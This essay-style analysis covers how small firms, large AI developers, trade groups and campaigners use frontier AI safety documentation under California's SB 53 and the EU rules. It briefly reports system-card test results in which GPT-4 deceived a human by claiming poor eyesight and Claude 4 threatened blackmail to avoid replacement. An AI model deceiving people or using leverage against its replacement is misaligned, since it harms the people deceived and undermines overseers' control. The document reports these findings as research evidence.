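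There is little evidence on what information small firms receive from providers. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop. A small legal-technology firm told them it had no real insight into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance extremely difficult for high-risk uses. The forklift maker Jungheinrich described a "chicken-and-egg problem", in which the provider can't supply everything a customer needs because it doesn't know what the customer will use the model for. The interviews took place in September and October 2025, soon after the duty began, so practice may have improved. Hacker and colleagues didn't measure how often firms asked providers for information or what they received.

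Few public model pages mention the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million cards on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found only 1,394 that mentioned it in a relevant way. Most of these contained short statements about who was responsible for compliance, and some passed that responsibility to users. One developer claimed an exemption because the model's training had used too little computing power, but that threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act. Developers may still comply without mentioning the law, and many models may be exempt.

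A firm that doesn't get the information can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the firm must identify itself, show that it qualifies and give enough detail for officials to assess the alleged breach. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a small firm may still hesitate to report a supplier it can't easily replace.

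### Copying frameworks, tests and threat models

Small firms could also use published documents as templates for their own. So far, this claim is based mostly on reasoning, because the studies of model cards don't follow any small firm that adapted a frontier developer's framework.

The basic structure of a framework is easy to copy. The recruitment company might name one risk, that the model scores identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's name. It could set a limit on the acceptable difference, test the model by swapping the names on 200 CVs, and promise not to release a version that exceeds the limit until someone has fixed the problem. This might take a few days and needs no specialist in weapons or computer security, though a statistician could help choose the limit.

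Several ready-made checklists are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes the full criteria that SaferAI used to score developers, but these criteria are designed for companies with many more staff. The EU's Model Documentation Form comes in a fillable version. Chae and colleagues offer a template for recording where an open-weight model came from and how it behaved under realistic misuse. The questions from Punzi and colleagues are closest to what the recruitment company needs, although the researchers wrote them with a large bank.

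Tests are easiest to reuse when they come with data and software. One developer told Tang and colleagues that he had chosen FairFace, a public test for gender, race and age bias, because it was easy to add to his code and let him compare his model with others. He didn't test for false answers, partly because he rarely saw companies using such tests. The tests that large developers publish may therefore influence what smaller ones measure, and a risk that large developers ignore could go untested throughout the industry. Published tests don't suit every product. A developer of a storytelling model found no good benchmark for stories and had to judge the output himself.

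A threat model describes who might misuse or attack a system, and how. Frontier developers worry about someone seeking help with a biological weapon, while the recruitment company has to worry about applicants who hide instructions in their CVs and employers who want to screen out older people. The company can copy the method of listing attackers, their aims and their likely techniques, but it has to fill in most of the list itself.

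Copying the wording is riskier than copying the method. General warnings are easy to paste into a new card but don't inform customers about the product. Copying a promise the firm can't keep is worse. If the recruitment company copied a larger developer's pledge to have outside experts test every release and then couldn't afford them, it would mislead its customers. SB 53 wouldn't apply, but California's Unfair Competition Law could, because it doesn't require a company to be large.

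## How large companies and lobbying groups use the documentation

Large developers write most frontier AI documentation, and they also use it. It can help them learn what competitors are doing, show regulators that they obey the law, or argue about what the law should require. A company that publishes early can also influence the format others must later follow. There is good public evidence that companies shape disclosure rules, but less that they quote particular safety documents when they lobby, and hardly any about how they read each other's documents.

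### Learning about rivals

Competitors are probably the best-equipped readers of a system card, since their staff run many of the same tests. They may learn which dangers another company takes seriously and which safeguards it considers practical. But companies have little reason to disclose what they learn this way, so the evidence for it is indirect.

Anthropic at least keeps track of what others publish. In a letter supporting California's SB 53, it noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own. The State Assembly reproduced the letter in its September 2025 analysis of the bill. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what such policies share, including timetables for testing and procedures for updating the policy. There are also differences, and Nvidia and Cohere, for example, focus more on risks in particular fields than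 on catastrophes. The similarities could come from copying, but they could also come from the voluntary commitments that several of these companies have in common.

Trade associations seem to assume that outsiders will search these documents for trade secrets. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in a joint letter that SB 53 should exempt trade secrets altogether, instead of making companies justify each redaction.

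### Showing compliance

OpenAI (2026) named both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice when it announced its Frontier Governance Framework, so one document can serve regulators in both California and the EU. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note to clients, similarly recommends a single compliance programme for California, New York and Illinois. Combining requirements this way saves a large company work and gives outsiders fewer documents to read.

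OpenAI had earlier asked for much more. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, its chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed a parallel scheme such as the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplication and that federal experts could run tests a state couldn't. OpenAI would probably have qualified at once, since it had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and it already had a federal testing commitment.

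This convenience would have left outsiders with less information. Under the Code, developers send the full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary at most, while an agreement with a federal agency may not require them to publish anything. A developer could have complied with California's law without showing its framework to anyone in the state, and the Midas Project would have had no basis for an SB 53 complaint. The final law contains a much narrower version, in which Cal OES can recognise a federal rule only if it is at least as strict as the state's.

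### Citing safety documents in lobbying

Few submissions cite a specific safety document. The clearest exception is Anthropic's letter on SB 53, in which the company cited its system cards and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading companies already followed, and that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The argument may be sound, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make it, since the bill would cost it little and would bind rivals that published less.

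Other companies and associations cited different evidence. Lehane's 2025 letter mentions OpenAI's arrangements with governments but no system card or framework. In the passages the committee reproduced, the three trade associations relied mainly on the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. A year earlier, SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, partly because leading firms were already working with the federal AI Safety Institute. A lobbyist may find it safer to cite cooperation with an agency than to cite a framework, which a legislator could read and find vague.

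Companies have also argued that testing is too immature to write into law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 gave the "nascency" of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too soon. OpenAI had used the word "nascent" in a 2023 response to a federal consultation. This argument is in tension with system cards full of test results. A company can consistently believe that a test is good enough to guide its own decisions and too crude for a statute, but then it should tell the card's readers how far they can rely on the test.

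In the SB 53 debate, legislative staff used system cards to illustrate the risk of losing control of AI. The committee's analysis cited OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which described how the model had tried during testing to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and had claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. The analysis also cited the card for Claude 4. Anthropic's testers had told that model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model had indicated that it would blackmail him or her. The committee acknowledged that these were research settings. A company's card can therefore become evidence for regulating the company, which may be another reason why opponents of a bill don't draw attention to their own cards.

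The best evidence on federal policy comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which counted citations in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations, after excluding very short comments and mass mailings. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil-society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies speaking from experience and associations making the legal case.

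The study doesn't count system cards separately. Most would probably fall, along with news articles and company blogs, under "websites", the category businesses cited most. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper on AI companies' federal lobbying, describes a different tactic, in which companies offered the US government voluntary cooperation in exchange for regulatory relief and presented themselves as essential to national security.

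### Shaping the rules

In July 2025 Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a disclosure rule that federal, state or international authorities could adopt. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* gives the details, which resemble the laws that followed. The rule would exempt start-ups and apply only to companies above certain thresholds, and each of those companies would write and follow its own framework for catastrophic risks.

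This resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's proposal shaped the laws. Wiener was also following the governor's experts, and several companies already had such frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes the emerging consensus to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies".

The amendments to SB 53 are better evidence of influence, because the committee wrote that they were meant to address opponents' concerns. According to the California State Assembly's earlier analysis, the bill as it stood in July 2025 required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments in full. Developers also had to disclose how much access outside testers had received, any limits on what those testers could reveal, and the reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The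 committee proposed adding yearly independent audits from 2030 and exempting companies with revenue under $100 million.

By September the bill asked only for summaries of the assessments and the extent of outside involvement. It no longer required audits, and its revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The three trade associations thanked legislators for reducing the level of detail. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public Press that industry lobbying had weakened the law. Much of the material removed would have helped outsiders judge a developer's claims. For example, a reader who knows that testers had four days and couldn't publish their doubts will trust a good result less.

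The final law also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July bill covered any loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property", but the final law dropped property damage. The earlier wording might have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, depending on what a court counted as damage.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues make a similar complaint about Europe's Code of Practice in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Companies helped draft the code, and Birhane and colleagues argue that it grew weaker at each stage until human rights protections became optional. They also found 249 instances of industry influence in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. They warn that this count doesn't measure how far companies have captured regulators. A change between two drafts also doesn't by itself show who caused it.

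### OpenAI's call to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Engadget, it proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout model development.

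OpenAI had opposed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, from September 2026, nevertheless listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, found a similar line in the August post "a little funny", though he welcomed the request itself. He thought it helped to have OpenAI say that a model can be dangerous before its release, an idea policymakers still find novel.

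Some critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to protect its lead. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Fortune that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews would create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Kimura also accepted that such protections might be necessary. AI Squared sells AI control systems and could gain from stricter rules, which makes his criticism a little more credible.

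How much the rules would protect OpenAI from competition depends on whom they cover. If California kept the $500 million revenue threshold, start-ups below it would pay nothing, and the cost would fall on large rivals that hadn't yet built such monitoring. If the rules covered every developer above the computing threshold, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would also have to pay. In September, Lehane wrote that national safety requirements should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". This weakens the criticism as it applies to small firms, but OpenAI could still gain an advantage over a company about to cross the threshold.

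Lehane also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. This would help the victims but wouldn't give regulators the full list of incidents that California and the European Commission have been seeking. He did support separate federal reporting requirements.

The August request came in the last days of California's legislative session. In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405 on independent audits, and admitted it had previously declined to endorse some of the four. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that some companies now asking for regulation had pushed less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws.

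### Illinois and a national model

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits, before the governor signed it. Crowell & Moring point out that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework the day the Illinois House unanimously passed the bill, and describe the framework as written to match all three state laws. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Illinois. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028, so the company has time to adapt the document.

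A company that writes its own framework also decides much of what its Illinois auditor will examine. OpenAI's support for audits is a real concession compared with its position in 2025, but it would matter more if the framework's promises were more specific.

OpenAI calls its wider strategy "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued that states should pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. He wanted each state to require a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. He warned that further additions would cause "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules that diverts resources, especially at small companies. Matching laws would make developers' documents easier to compare, but a state that wanted better incident reports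 or coverage of discrimination would have to depart from the shared standard.

OpenAI also offered Congress a blueprint in June 2026 for turning the state laws into federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the blueprint appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. A legislator's office with two technology advisers may find it much easier to edit a finished proposal than to write one.

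### The "AI Model Facts" label

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wants less mandatory disclosure. Matt Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes that the law require only a short fact sheet with each new base model. The developer would have to update it when something important changed, and anything longer, such as a system card, would remain voluntary. The table compares his fact sheet with SB 53.

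| Information | AI Model Facts | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Yes | All frontier developers |
| Supported languages | Yes | All frontier developers |
| Restrictions on use | Through links to terms of service | All frontier developers |
| Date when the training data ends | Yes | No |
| Location of the developer's headquarters | Yes | No |
| Standard benchmark results | Possibly | No |
| Types of output and intended uses | No | All frontier developers |
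| Website and a way to contact the developer | No | All frontier developers |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and results | No | Summaries from large developers |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | No | Large developers |

Perault argues that longer disclosures hurt start-ups because the law punishes errors and a small company may not have a lawyer, while a large platform can divide the work among its legal and policy teams. His argument is plausible in general, but it hardly applies to SB 53. Most start-ups have no obligations under it, and one that trains a frontier model must usually publish only the short basic report, which contains about as much information as Perault's label. Producing benchmark results for the label could take more work than anything in that report.

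His argument is stronger against the EU's rules, which set a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold. It could also apply to more American companies later. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models above the American threshold will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The heavier duties would still apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

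The three trade associations made almost the opposite complaint about SB 53, arguing that it wrongly focused on large companies because a small company can also build a dangerous model. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The governor's experts had raised the same concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, found in *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* that AI start-ups were even more opaque than established companies. Exempting small firms saves them money but leaves their customers with less information.

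Perault also argues that many disclosure mandates would violate the First Amendment. Governments can generally make companies disclose commercial information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if doing so isn't unduly burdensome. He cites two cases in which federal appeals judges ruled against California, one over assessments of online risks to children and the other over social media companies' reports on how they moderate content. A release date clearly passes this test, but a forecast of catastrophe might not. SB 53 asks a company to summarise assessments made under its own framework, which seems closer to a fact than a forecast, but a court could disagree.

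The label would help a small firm choose a model. The recruitment company, for example, could compare languages and benchmark results in a minute. But the label contains no safety results, so a watchdog or regulator would have almost no use for it. Perault hopes companies will compete to publish more, and thinks others may imitate Anthropic's safety policy. The late report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing one for GPT-4.1 suggest that competition isn't enough. A better rule would probably require the label for everyone's convenience and still require the longer documents from the largest developers.

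### Transparency-washing

Accusations of transparency-washing cover more than token disclosures. Yew and Judge explain how companies could use safety tests to look accountable while avoiding real constraints. A company promises to add safeguards if a test finds a danger, and publishes the results. Regulators come to see the company as the technical authority and leave the matter to voluntary standards. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless, and a company could run them sincerely and still benefit in this way.

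*Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the industry's response to California's SB 1047. Industry expertise had led the government's work on AI safety, but large parts of the industry fought the bill, which proposed basic documentation and review for a narrow class of models. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recalls a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors who fund expensive training won't accept limits on their returns.

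A published commitment can give outsiders something to enforce. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary standards have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, and a company can't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. California's SB 53 makes some commitments legally binding, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's published assurances.

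This reply is convincing only for promises precise enough that people can tell when they are broken, like the one behind the Midas Project's February complaint. The late amendments to SB 53 also protect false statements about risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Honest mistakes deserve some protection, but the exception makes it harder to punish a company for an overconfident system card.

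Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that SB 53 isn't enough and contrasts it with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections, verification and continuous monitoring. An inspector can find a problem that the company left out of its documents. Disclosure can prompt an inspection, but California has no inspectors of frontier AI.

### Campaign groups as lobbyists

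Safety groups lobby too. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute registered their support. The Midas Project has since filed complaints under the law, and the institute grades companies on the documents the law requires. These groups may be right about the law's merits, but they also wanted a law that makes their own work easier. Officials should take that interest into account when weighing their submissions, as they should with Anthropic's.

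Tran and colleagues found that organisations of every kind commonly cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, about 5% of the total, made 55% of all self-citations. They were thirteen civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Civil-society groups cite more sources than businesses, but three letters citing the same institute's report give an official only one piece of evidence.

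Campaigners can also mislead people with a system card. Someone who cites the Claude blackmail test without explaining that researchers constructed the situation is as selective as a company that publishes only its best scores. Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint about missing technical details is easier to check, because anyone can look for them in the developers' documents.

Many civil-rights and consumer advocates want rules that don't depend on documentation. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* calls for bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before deployment, limits on data collection and stronger antitrust enforcement. According to its full title, weak regulation is as bad as none. That seems too strong for SB 53, which turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. But a catastrophic-risk summary does nothing for a tenant wrongly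 rejected by a landlord's software, and a legislature that has just passed a disclosure law may feel less pressure to help her.

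## Why large releases favour actors with more resources

Large companies and their trade associations can keep up with what AI developers publish because it is part of somebody's job, while a four-person recruitment company has nobody to spare. This suggests that when developers publish a lot of safety documentation, most of the gain goes to readers who already have the staff, expertise and tools to process it.

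Large releases favour actors with more resources in the sense that those actors gain more from them. A small firm may get something useful from a system card and still fall further behind a bank that gets more from it.

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether large releases of frontier AI documentation favour actors with more resources. Such a test would give the same system card to organisations of different sizes and record which of them changed a decision because of it. For now, the claim rests on an argument about the resources needed to use a large release, a survey of opinions on current AI transparency, and research on other kinds of disclosure.

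### The cost of using a release

A reader will use a release when the gain they expect from it is larger than a fixed cost plus a cost for each page:

expected gain > fixed cost + (cost per page × number of pages)

Readers must first learn or buy what they need to understand the first page, such as enough statistical expertise to tell a real difference between two scores from noise. After that, each page mostly takes time. The expected gain from reading is the value of the reader's decision multiplied by the chance that reading improves it, so it depends on their power to act. A watchdog that doubts the attorney general will take up its complaint has less reason to read than a bank that can refuse to buy.

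Suppose, for illustration, that a system card has 250 pages, a careful reader needs three minutes per page, and developers publish 60 such documents a year. Reading one card takes 12.5 hours, and reading all of them takes 750 hours, nearly half of one person's working year. A two-person group would spend almost a quarter of its time on reading before contacting any journalists or legislators. A firm with 40 people in its policy, security and purchasing teams would spend about 1% of those teams' time.

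The time needed to learn how to judge the tests widens this gap, because it is the same however many documents someone reads. If learning to judge tests in biology and computer security takes 400 hours, that is less than seven hours per document for someone who reads all 60, but 200 hours per document for someone who reads two.

The gain from reading also grows with the size of the decision. If an hour of work costs $60, the 250-page card costs $750 to read. The recruitment company expects to save only $500 by choosing a better model, so it doesn't read the card, but a bank that expects to save $100,000 does. At 50 pages, the card would cost $150 to read and both would read it. Extra pages therefore first deter the readers with the least to gain, although a specialist may find the most valuable information in those pages.

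Real cards can be this long. In June 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews them regularly, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's latest card was 319 pages long and that he would skip parts of it. In September he reviewed another Anthropic card in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. That card had more than 200 pages, "as per usual", and he concentrated on what had changed. Concentrating on changes is a sensible way to save time, but it only works for someone who knows the earlier cards.

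The rule overstates the burden in one respect, because few people need every page. The recruitment company could search the file for "prompt injection" and read only the four relevant pages. It would first have to know the term, and learning it is part of the fixed effort of using the file.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

The most relevant evidence on AI comes from Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* They surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers (including people who advise on policy). Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of transparency, such as source citations, privacy information, independent audits and public documentation, and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. Smith and colleagues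 subtracted availability from importance, both on a scale of 0 to 100, to measure the gap between what people wanted and what they thought they were getting.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
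| Average importance | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| Average gap, according to the text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap, according to the note to a chart | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |

The two sets of gaps differ slightly, but in both, end-users have the largest gap and builders the smallest. The three groups considered transparency about equally important, so the difference between groups comes almost entirely from how much transparency they thought was available.

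The survey measures perception, since Smith and colleagues didn't check which tools had documentation. An end-user who reported that none existed may have been using a model with a 300-page system card. That answer would still be informative, because a document doesn't help intended readers who can't find it. Ninety-seven respondents didn't know whether their tool had public documentation, and Smith and colleagues left such answers out when they calculated availability.

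End-users also seemed to value the documents less. Those who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. In another part of the survey, respondents imagined asking a chatbot about a headache and chose the three kinds of transparency that would help them most. Only 6% of end-users chose a public document on the system's design, data, limits and risks, while 74% chose sources for the answer. That choice is reasonable, because they couldn't learn from a system card whether a headache is serious. Most end-users can expect to gain little from reading a system card, even a shorter one.

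Builders responded differently when they had to choose between models for a product. The share who put at least one governance feature among their top three rose from 56% in a low-stakes scenario to 77%. These features included documentation, an audit and a comparison of test results. People seem to want documentation when they have a decision that depends on it.

The survey only partly supports the claim, because it compares roles, not resources. A builder who works alone may have fewer resources than an end-user at a large bank. The survey also doesn't show that anyone used a system card to make a decision. Recruitment may have exaggerated the differences between roles too. Smith and colleagues found 110 of the 400 respondents through their professional networks, which were their main source of policymakers. Policymakers who know a transparency researcher are probably more likely than others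 to have heard of system cards.

### Short forms in local government

Length is not the main problem, so shorter documents would not solve it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a short document, the AI FactSheet, which hundreds of vendors have completed. It was created by the GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 mostly state and local public bodies in the United States. The FactSheet asks a company that sells AI to governments 23 open-ended questions about how its system works, what data it uses and how the company tested it. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who write or use the forms and examined 39 completed ones.

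Many agencies had trouble interpreting even the FactSheet, which is short. The Coalition mostly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers, and some governments are much better at this than others. Kuehnert and colleagues used reviewers with AI expertise for their own analysis, partly because purchasing staff may not have the knowledge to assess a company's technical claims. Shortening a document reduces the reading, but agencies still need the expertise to interpret it.

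Many of the forms also lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that buyers need. Officials wanted evidence for a purchasing decision, while companies often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation with the company. This seems right, but it also takes time and expertise. A town of 20,000 people is less likely than a city to have a privacy specialist who can ask good follow-up questions, so it may have to accept the company's first answer.

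### Land records in southern India

Researchers on open government data have argued about unequal use for much longer. One of their best-known cases is Bhoomi, a land records programme in the Indian state of Karnataka. Rajeev Chawla, the state's secretary for e-governance, gives the official account in *Bhoomi*. The state computerised 20 million records covering 6.7 million farmers, replacing registers that 9,000 village accountants had kept by hand. Chawla argued that open records let citizens challenge arbitrary decisions and reduced the discretion of local officials.

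Another paper, *Bhoomi*, by Benjamin, Bhuvaneswari and colleagues, examined the programme's effects in and around Bangalore. Gurstein's *Open Data* (2010) made their work famous by summarising its finding that the records' main users were companies and people with middle or high incomes, who used them to gain land from the poor. They could pay surveyors and lawyers to look for mistakes and gaps in the titles, and then challenge the owners or find officials to bribe. Everyone had equal access in theory, but Gurstein wrote that the ability to benefit was "directly proportional to the already existing resources" of each user.

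Bhuvaneswari Raman, who worked on the original study, later reported in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* that property developers became a dominant group among those viewing the records. Anyone who knew a plot's survey number could look up its legal status, which helped developers find plots in dispute. They combined this information with money, physical force and news of family crises to press owners to sell. Some landowners told researchers that open records had weakened their bargaining position. The database may also have reduced the value of smaller developers' main resource, their knowledge of the local history and the people involved.

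Openness was only one cause of the harm. LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013) explains that the state also made the digital record the only legal proof of title, so courts no longer accepted many of the other papers poorer people relied on. Large developers had lobbied for digitised titles because unclear ownership made it hard for them to assemble big plots. If the state had published the same data but continued to recognise the older papers, small farmers might have lost much less. Raman's evidence comes from interviews and observation, which can show how something happens but not how often.

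The comparison with AI is imperfect because a buyer who uses land records well may gain at the owner's expense, while a bank that reads a system card takes nothing from the recruitment company. The land records case is therefore better evidence that people use open information unequally than that publishing AI safety documents would hurt anyone.

Work by the British nonprofit mySociety found that civic technology built on government data or services benefited privileged groups most, according to a literature summary by GSDRC, a research service on international development.

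### Freedom-of-information requests in the United States

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from federal agencies. Congress expected journalists to be among its most important users, but *FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016) shows that companies make most of the requests at some of the six agencies it studied. In 2013, commercial requesters made 69% of requests at the Securities and Exchange Commission and 79% at the Environmental Protection Agency. *Inside FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016) reports that they made about three-quarters of requests at the Food and Drug Administration, although Kwoka also gives a figure of 85%. She cites an earlier study of one month's records from 17 departments and agencies, in which journalists made only 6% of requests.

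Companies use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to learn about competitors, investigate firms they may buy and prepare lawsuits. Some request records in bulk and sell access to them at high prices. Taxpayers cover most of the cost of answering requests. The FDA spent $33.6 million on FOIA work in 2013 and recovered $328,438 from commercial requesters, about 1% of the total.

Companies can also learn from an empty reply to a records request. When the SEC answers that it has no investigative records on a company, an investor's advisers know that the risk of trouble with the regulator is probably lower, while an ordinary reader might think the request had failed. Experienced readers of AI documents can also learn from what is missing, as the Midas Project did when it noticed that OpenAI had left out its risk tiers.

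These numbers don't measure how much benefit each request produced. One journalist's request may lead to a story that changes a law, while a thousand commercial requests may only help a few firms bid for contracts. FOIA also differs from a published system card because each requester has to ask separately and wait for an answer.

Kwoka proposed that agencies publish more. About 80% of requests to the EPA were about the environmental history of a particular property, usually from consultants checking it before a sale. The EPA built an online tool, MyProperty, that lets anyone type in an address and get the information a request would have produced. Consultants probably still use it most, but a family buying a house can now get the same report in minutes. MyProperty is good evidence that a large release doesn't have to favour large organisations, as long as each reader can get the small part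 relevant to them.

### Secrecy and intermediaries

The advantage that large releases give to actors with more resources is not a reason for developers to publish less. Downes, in *Open Data*, replied to Gurstein that closed paper records can't have helped the poor, because the less open the data, the wealthier a person must be to benefit from it. Gurstein also supported open data, which he called necessary for democracy, and he wanted governments to add the training, tools and internet access that people need to use it. Raman also denies that she is arguing for opacity, and Smith and colleagues warn against using their survey to justify cutting documentation.

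Secrecy would probably suit large AI customers. A bank can negotiate for test results under a confidentiality agreement, and a rival developer can hire a former employee of the company. Bommasani and colleagues point out that publishing what competitors already know does a developer little harm and can benefit everyone else. If powerful readers already have the information, publication mainly helps less powerful ones.

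Access on request can also be unequal. In a column, Cuillier (2026) describes research in which officials sometimes looked up a requester's name online and were more likely to answer a professor than a doorman or a cleaner. Raman describes a group of Dalits, members of a marginalised caste, who used India's Right to Information Act to request old survey maps from a forest department so they could challenge a wealthier man's claim to three acres of land. The department gave only evasive replies, and the group's best evidence was an old village register they got through family connections. If the department had put its maps online, the group wouldn't have needed its cooperation, although it might still have needed a lawyer.

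Publication can help small readers while widening the gap between them and larger ones. Suppose a bank gains 60 from what it can learn privately about a model, and a small firm gains nothing. After the developer publishes, the bank's total gain rises to 100 and the small firm's to 20. The small firm is better off, but the gap has grown from 60 to 80. The wider gap matters only if the two compete. If they were lobbying over the same bill, for example, the bank's better-informed argument might defeat the small firm's.

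Intermediaries can narrow the gap by reading on behalf of others. If one person spends 12.5 hours reading a card and 5,000 people read the resulting article, that is nine seconds of work on the card for each reader of the article. Groups that score companies do this for the whole industry. Bommasani and colleagues expect public disclosure to lead to accountability through the combined efforts of governments, the media, civil society and academics.

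This objection is strong, but it depends on intermediaries who share what they learn at a low price. The FOIA resellers are intermediaries too, and their prices exclude most people. Intermediaries also answer the questions their own audiences care about. A commentator who writes for people interested in advanced AI has little reason to check how a model treats the CVs of older applicants, so even ten good summaries of a system card may all leave out the page the recruitment company needs.

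### AI tools as readers

A document's length matters much less if an AI model can read it. A current model can read a 250-page card in minutes, find the passages on a topic, explain technical terms and compare the card with last year's. Mowshowitz advises readers who find his September review confusing to ask an AI model. In the earlier example, suppose a member of the two-person group asks a model to find 20 relevant passages in each card and spends three minutes checking each passage against the original. Each card then takes an hour instead of 12.5, and 60 cards take 60 hours instead of 750. The group could cover the whole industry in about 2% of its working time.

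Researchers are also building specialised tools. *PASTA* (2026) describes a tool that checks an AI system's documentation against several policies at once, which the researchers tested with people who had worked on such systems. *AI-Voyager* (2026) presents a system meant to help the public understand AI rules and argue for changes. Its designers compared two ways of working with AI and asked participants how they decided which information to trust, and whether either system seemed to steer them towards an interpretation. Neither tool was made specifically for system cards, though both could probably help with them.

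AI tools reduce the work needed per page and some of the work that doesn't depend on length. Where length is the main obstacle, this weakens the claim that large releases favour actors with more resources. The tools help less with the other steps towards using a document.

A chatbot could explain a system card, but people have to know that system cards exist before they can ask about one. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, every end-user used generative AI, and 59% of all respondents used it daily, but only 29% of end-users knew of system cards.

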